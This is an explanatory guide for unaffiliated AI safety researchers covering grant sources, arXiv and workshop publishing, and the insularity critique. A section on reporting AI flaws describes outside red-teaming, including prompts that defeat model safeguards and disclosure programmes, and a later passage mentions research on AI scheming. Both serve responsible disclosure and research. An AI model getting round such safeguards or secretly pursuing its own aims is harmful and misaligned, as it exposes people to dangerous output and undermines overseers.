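| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | A project or the test of an idea, including time and living costs | 1,359 grants worth $4.3 million |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | A full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity | 84 grants worth $5.3 million |
| Coefficient Giving, career funding | No stated range | Study, unpaid internships, career exploration | Accounts of four past recipients |
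| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | Early-stage projects | First report due by the end of 2026 |

A Rapid Grant from BlueDot Impact is the closest match for a project like Anaeli V.'s. The application takes about 15 minutes. The average grant is about $3,200, which would cover less than two weeks at the rate GovAI pays its Washington fellows. The maximum would cover about eleven weeks. The first 77 grants were roughly $650 each. They went mostly to people who had taken or taught BlueDot's courses, often to pay for computing, according to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. BlueDot doesn't say how many applications it rejects.

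Recipients of a BlueDot Impact Rapid Grant need written approval before they materially change how they use it. Someone who discovers halfway through that another team is doing the same study should therefore write to BlueDot before switching to a new question. BlueDot also lists India, Iran and Russia among the countries with restrictions, so applicants there should ask first.

BlueDot Impact considers earlier work on AI safety or biosecurity the most useful evidence in an application for a Career Transition Grant. It also considers strong work in other fields, and applicants with no work sample can explain how else it should judge them. This partly addresses Anaeli V.'s complaint that newcomers need a portfolio before anyone will help them build one.

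Coefficient Giving accepts applications from any country and aims to decide within six weeks. It asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV and a university transcript if the applicant has one. It wants to pay only where its money would make a difference, and may reduce the grant if the recipient finds other income. The programme supports careers, so applicants have to explain how a period of study would lead to useful work, as well as why the research question matters.

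One past recipient, Cecil Abungu, used a grant in 2020 to move from constitutional law to AI governance. He spent six months at what is now the Institute for Law & AI and six months with a team at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His case shows that a personal grant can pay for time inside an institution, where a researcher would be more likely to hear about unpublished studies. However, Coefficient Giving chose his story to advertise the programme, so it may not be typical.

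For years, many individuals applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants totalling almost $35 million from 2017. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it approved 37.4 per cent of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Half of the applications that weren't rejected immediately succeeded, so the fund's managers must have rejected about a quarter of all applications immediately. This approval rate is far higher than GovAI's one in 200, but the figures are more than three years old and include applications from organisations.

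The fund closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers explains that he and his colleagues had other work they considered more valuable. He also says that unusual grants, including some to individuals, took disproportionate time and created legal risks for the charity that ran the fund. The new Transformative AI Fund still makes such grants, and *Closing the LTFF* reports that the charity is trying to simplify the process.

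EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million and is trying to raise much more. If grants averaged $40,000, the initial money would pay for about 25 grants. EA Funds thinks the field already has many ways to train people and too few new organisations. Individuals can apply, but someone proposing a single paper would probably have a stronger case if they explained what it could lead to.

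Up to three-quarters of the old fund's remaining money was due to go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors choose evaluators and rely on their rankings. Lightcone Commons accepts applications from individuals and expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. An unaffiliated researcher could apply to both Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund, as long as they tell each funder about the other application.

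Other funding sources are closed or uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which was open to individuals, closed in January 2026. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* accepts applications from individuals all year, and its list of recipients includes someone described as independent. However, the institute is shifting the programme's focus and says it will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

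The Future of Life Institute will not take applications for its fellowships in the autumn of 2026 and has given no date for reopening applications. The fellowships supported doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so the pause affects few people who are unaffiliated now. It matters more to those who hoped to gain an affiliation by starting a doctorate on AI governance.

### Where an unaffiliated researcher can publish

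Computer science researchers often publish first on arXiv, a free online archive of papers that may not have been peer reviewed. Its moderators check that a paper is suitable but don't review it in depth. Since 21 January 2026, authors posting for the first time have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Previously, an email address from a reputable university or research institution was enough.

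The new rule formally removes an advantage that university researchers had. A doctoral student now needs an endorser too but can usually ask a supervisor, while someone without colleagues has to find one. Each arXiv abstract has a link that shows which of its authors can endorse, so a researcher can check the papers they cite and send their own paper to someone who qualifies. arXiv asks authors not to email many potential endorsers at once. A mentor or co-author from an earlier project is better to ask than a stranger.

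The endorser has to check that the paper belongs in the field, not that its results are correct. Some endorsers are still cautious about strangers. Martin Monperrus, who receives many requests, has published a three-step procedure. The first step requires a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, which could exclude a capable researcher who doesn't use the site.

Governance researchers face another restriction in arXiv's computer science section. Review articles and position papers must come with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review, and arXiv will probably reject those without it, The Decoder reported. arXiv introduced the requirement because people were using AI to produce large numbers of reviews with little original discussion. The requirement doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology.

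Many newcomers to governance begin with a literature review or an argument for a policy, which are the papers the rule delays. The survey of DNA suppliers would be easier to post because it collects new data. An essay arguing that suppliers should ask about AI would need peer review first, but its author could still publish it on a personal website or a forum, or send it to an institution that accepts policy proposals.

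Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a one-year suspension from arXiv, according to CERN Courier (2026). After that, arXiv will take their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. A researcher working alone has no co-author to notice a false reference, so they should open every source before submitting.

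Workshops at machine learning conferences offer another route. Many use double-blind review, in which reviewers don't see the authors' names or employers, and they often accept short papers and unfinished work. An unknown researcher can mention an acceptance in a grant application as an independent judgement of the work. A workshop acceptance may not satisfy arXiv's rule on position papers, because arXiv asks for acceptance at a journal or conference. Authors may also want to check whether someone has to attend in person, since travel and registration can cost more than the research.

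### Reporting a flaw in an AI system

Some findings, such as a prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions, need to reach an AI company before they reach the public. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for outsiders to report such flaws. The system borrows from computer security, where many companies invite outsiders to report weaknesses and promise not to sue those who follow the rules.

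They suggest a standard form on which the tester records details such as the model version, how to reproduce the flaw and who it could harm. Each company would run a disclosure programme that covers safety problems as well as security holes and protects people who test in good faith. They also want a shared channel for passing on reports, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on its competitors' models too. Without that channel, a person working alone would have to find the right contact at every company.

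Outside testers currently depend heavily on each company's promises. A company's terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and the company can close a tester's account. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. But this policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for discrimination.

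The EU code of practice offers stronger protection to a smaller group. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators access to their models. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing and publishing, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions. Someone who hasn't gone through a company's application process shouldn't assume this promise covers them. Before testing, they should read the company's terms and disclosure policy, and ask for written permission if the rules are unclear. They should also stay away from other users' data and stop once they have shown that a flaw exists.

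### The charge of insularity

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers have built a separate system for training, funding and publishing, and that their ideas get too little outside scrutiny. Many of these researchers live in the same few cities and depend on a small number of donors with ties to effective altruism. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

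The article gives some evidence that this has affected the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. Other researchers warned that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who taught sign language to apes fifty years ago. They thought a close community that already expects dangerous behaviour may be too quick to see it.

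Researchers who publish their own work reply that journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time AI may have changed considerably. Peer review is also seriously flawed, since some overworked reviewers now leave the job to ChatGPT. A researcher with no employer can post a result on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers read, and may get detailed comments within days. The same paper could take months at a journal, and the researcher might have no salary in the meantime.

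This is a good reason to publish early, but it doesn't show that the field is open to outsiders. Anyone can post on LessWrong, but to join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, researchers must first earn the trust of existing members. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for his team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. He has no institution to protect, which suggests the preference comes from lack of time as much as from snobbery. Transformer's reporting is based on interviews and examples, so it can't show how much good work by strangers goes unread.

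The small circle of funders creates a similar difficulty. If three funders each had a 20 per cent chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, the chance of at least one grant would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If they all relied on the same judgement, it would still be 20 per cent. The actual chance is somewhere between the two. BlueDot and Coefficient Giving reviewed some applications together in 2026, and the former head of the Long-Term Future Fund advises the fund's successor. After two rejections from these funders, a researcher may do better applying to a university, a government scheme or a foundation from another field than to a third funder in the same circle.

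On balance, the charge of insularity is convincing about who gets attention, but it is a weaker argument for waiting on journals. A researcher can post a paper immediately and still submit it to a workshop with double-blind review, if the workshop allows earlier posting. They can also ask someone outside AI safety to check it. For the survey of DNA suppliers, that could be a university biosecurity officer, who would know how laboratories order DNA and might never have read an AI safety forum.
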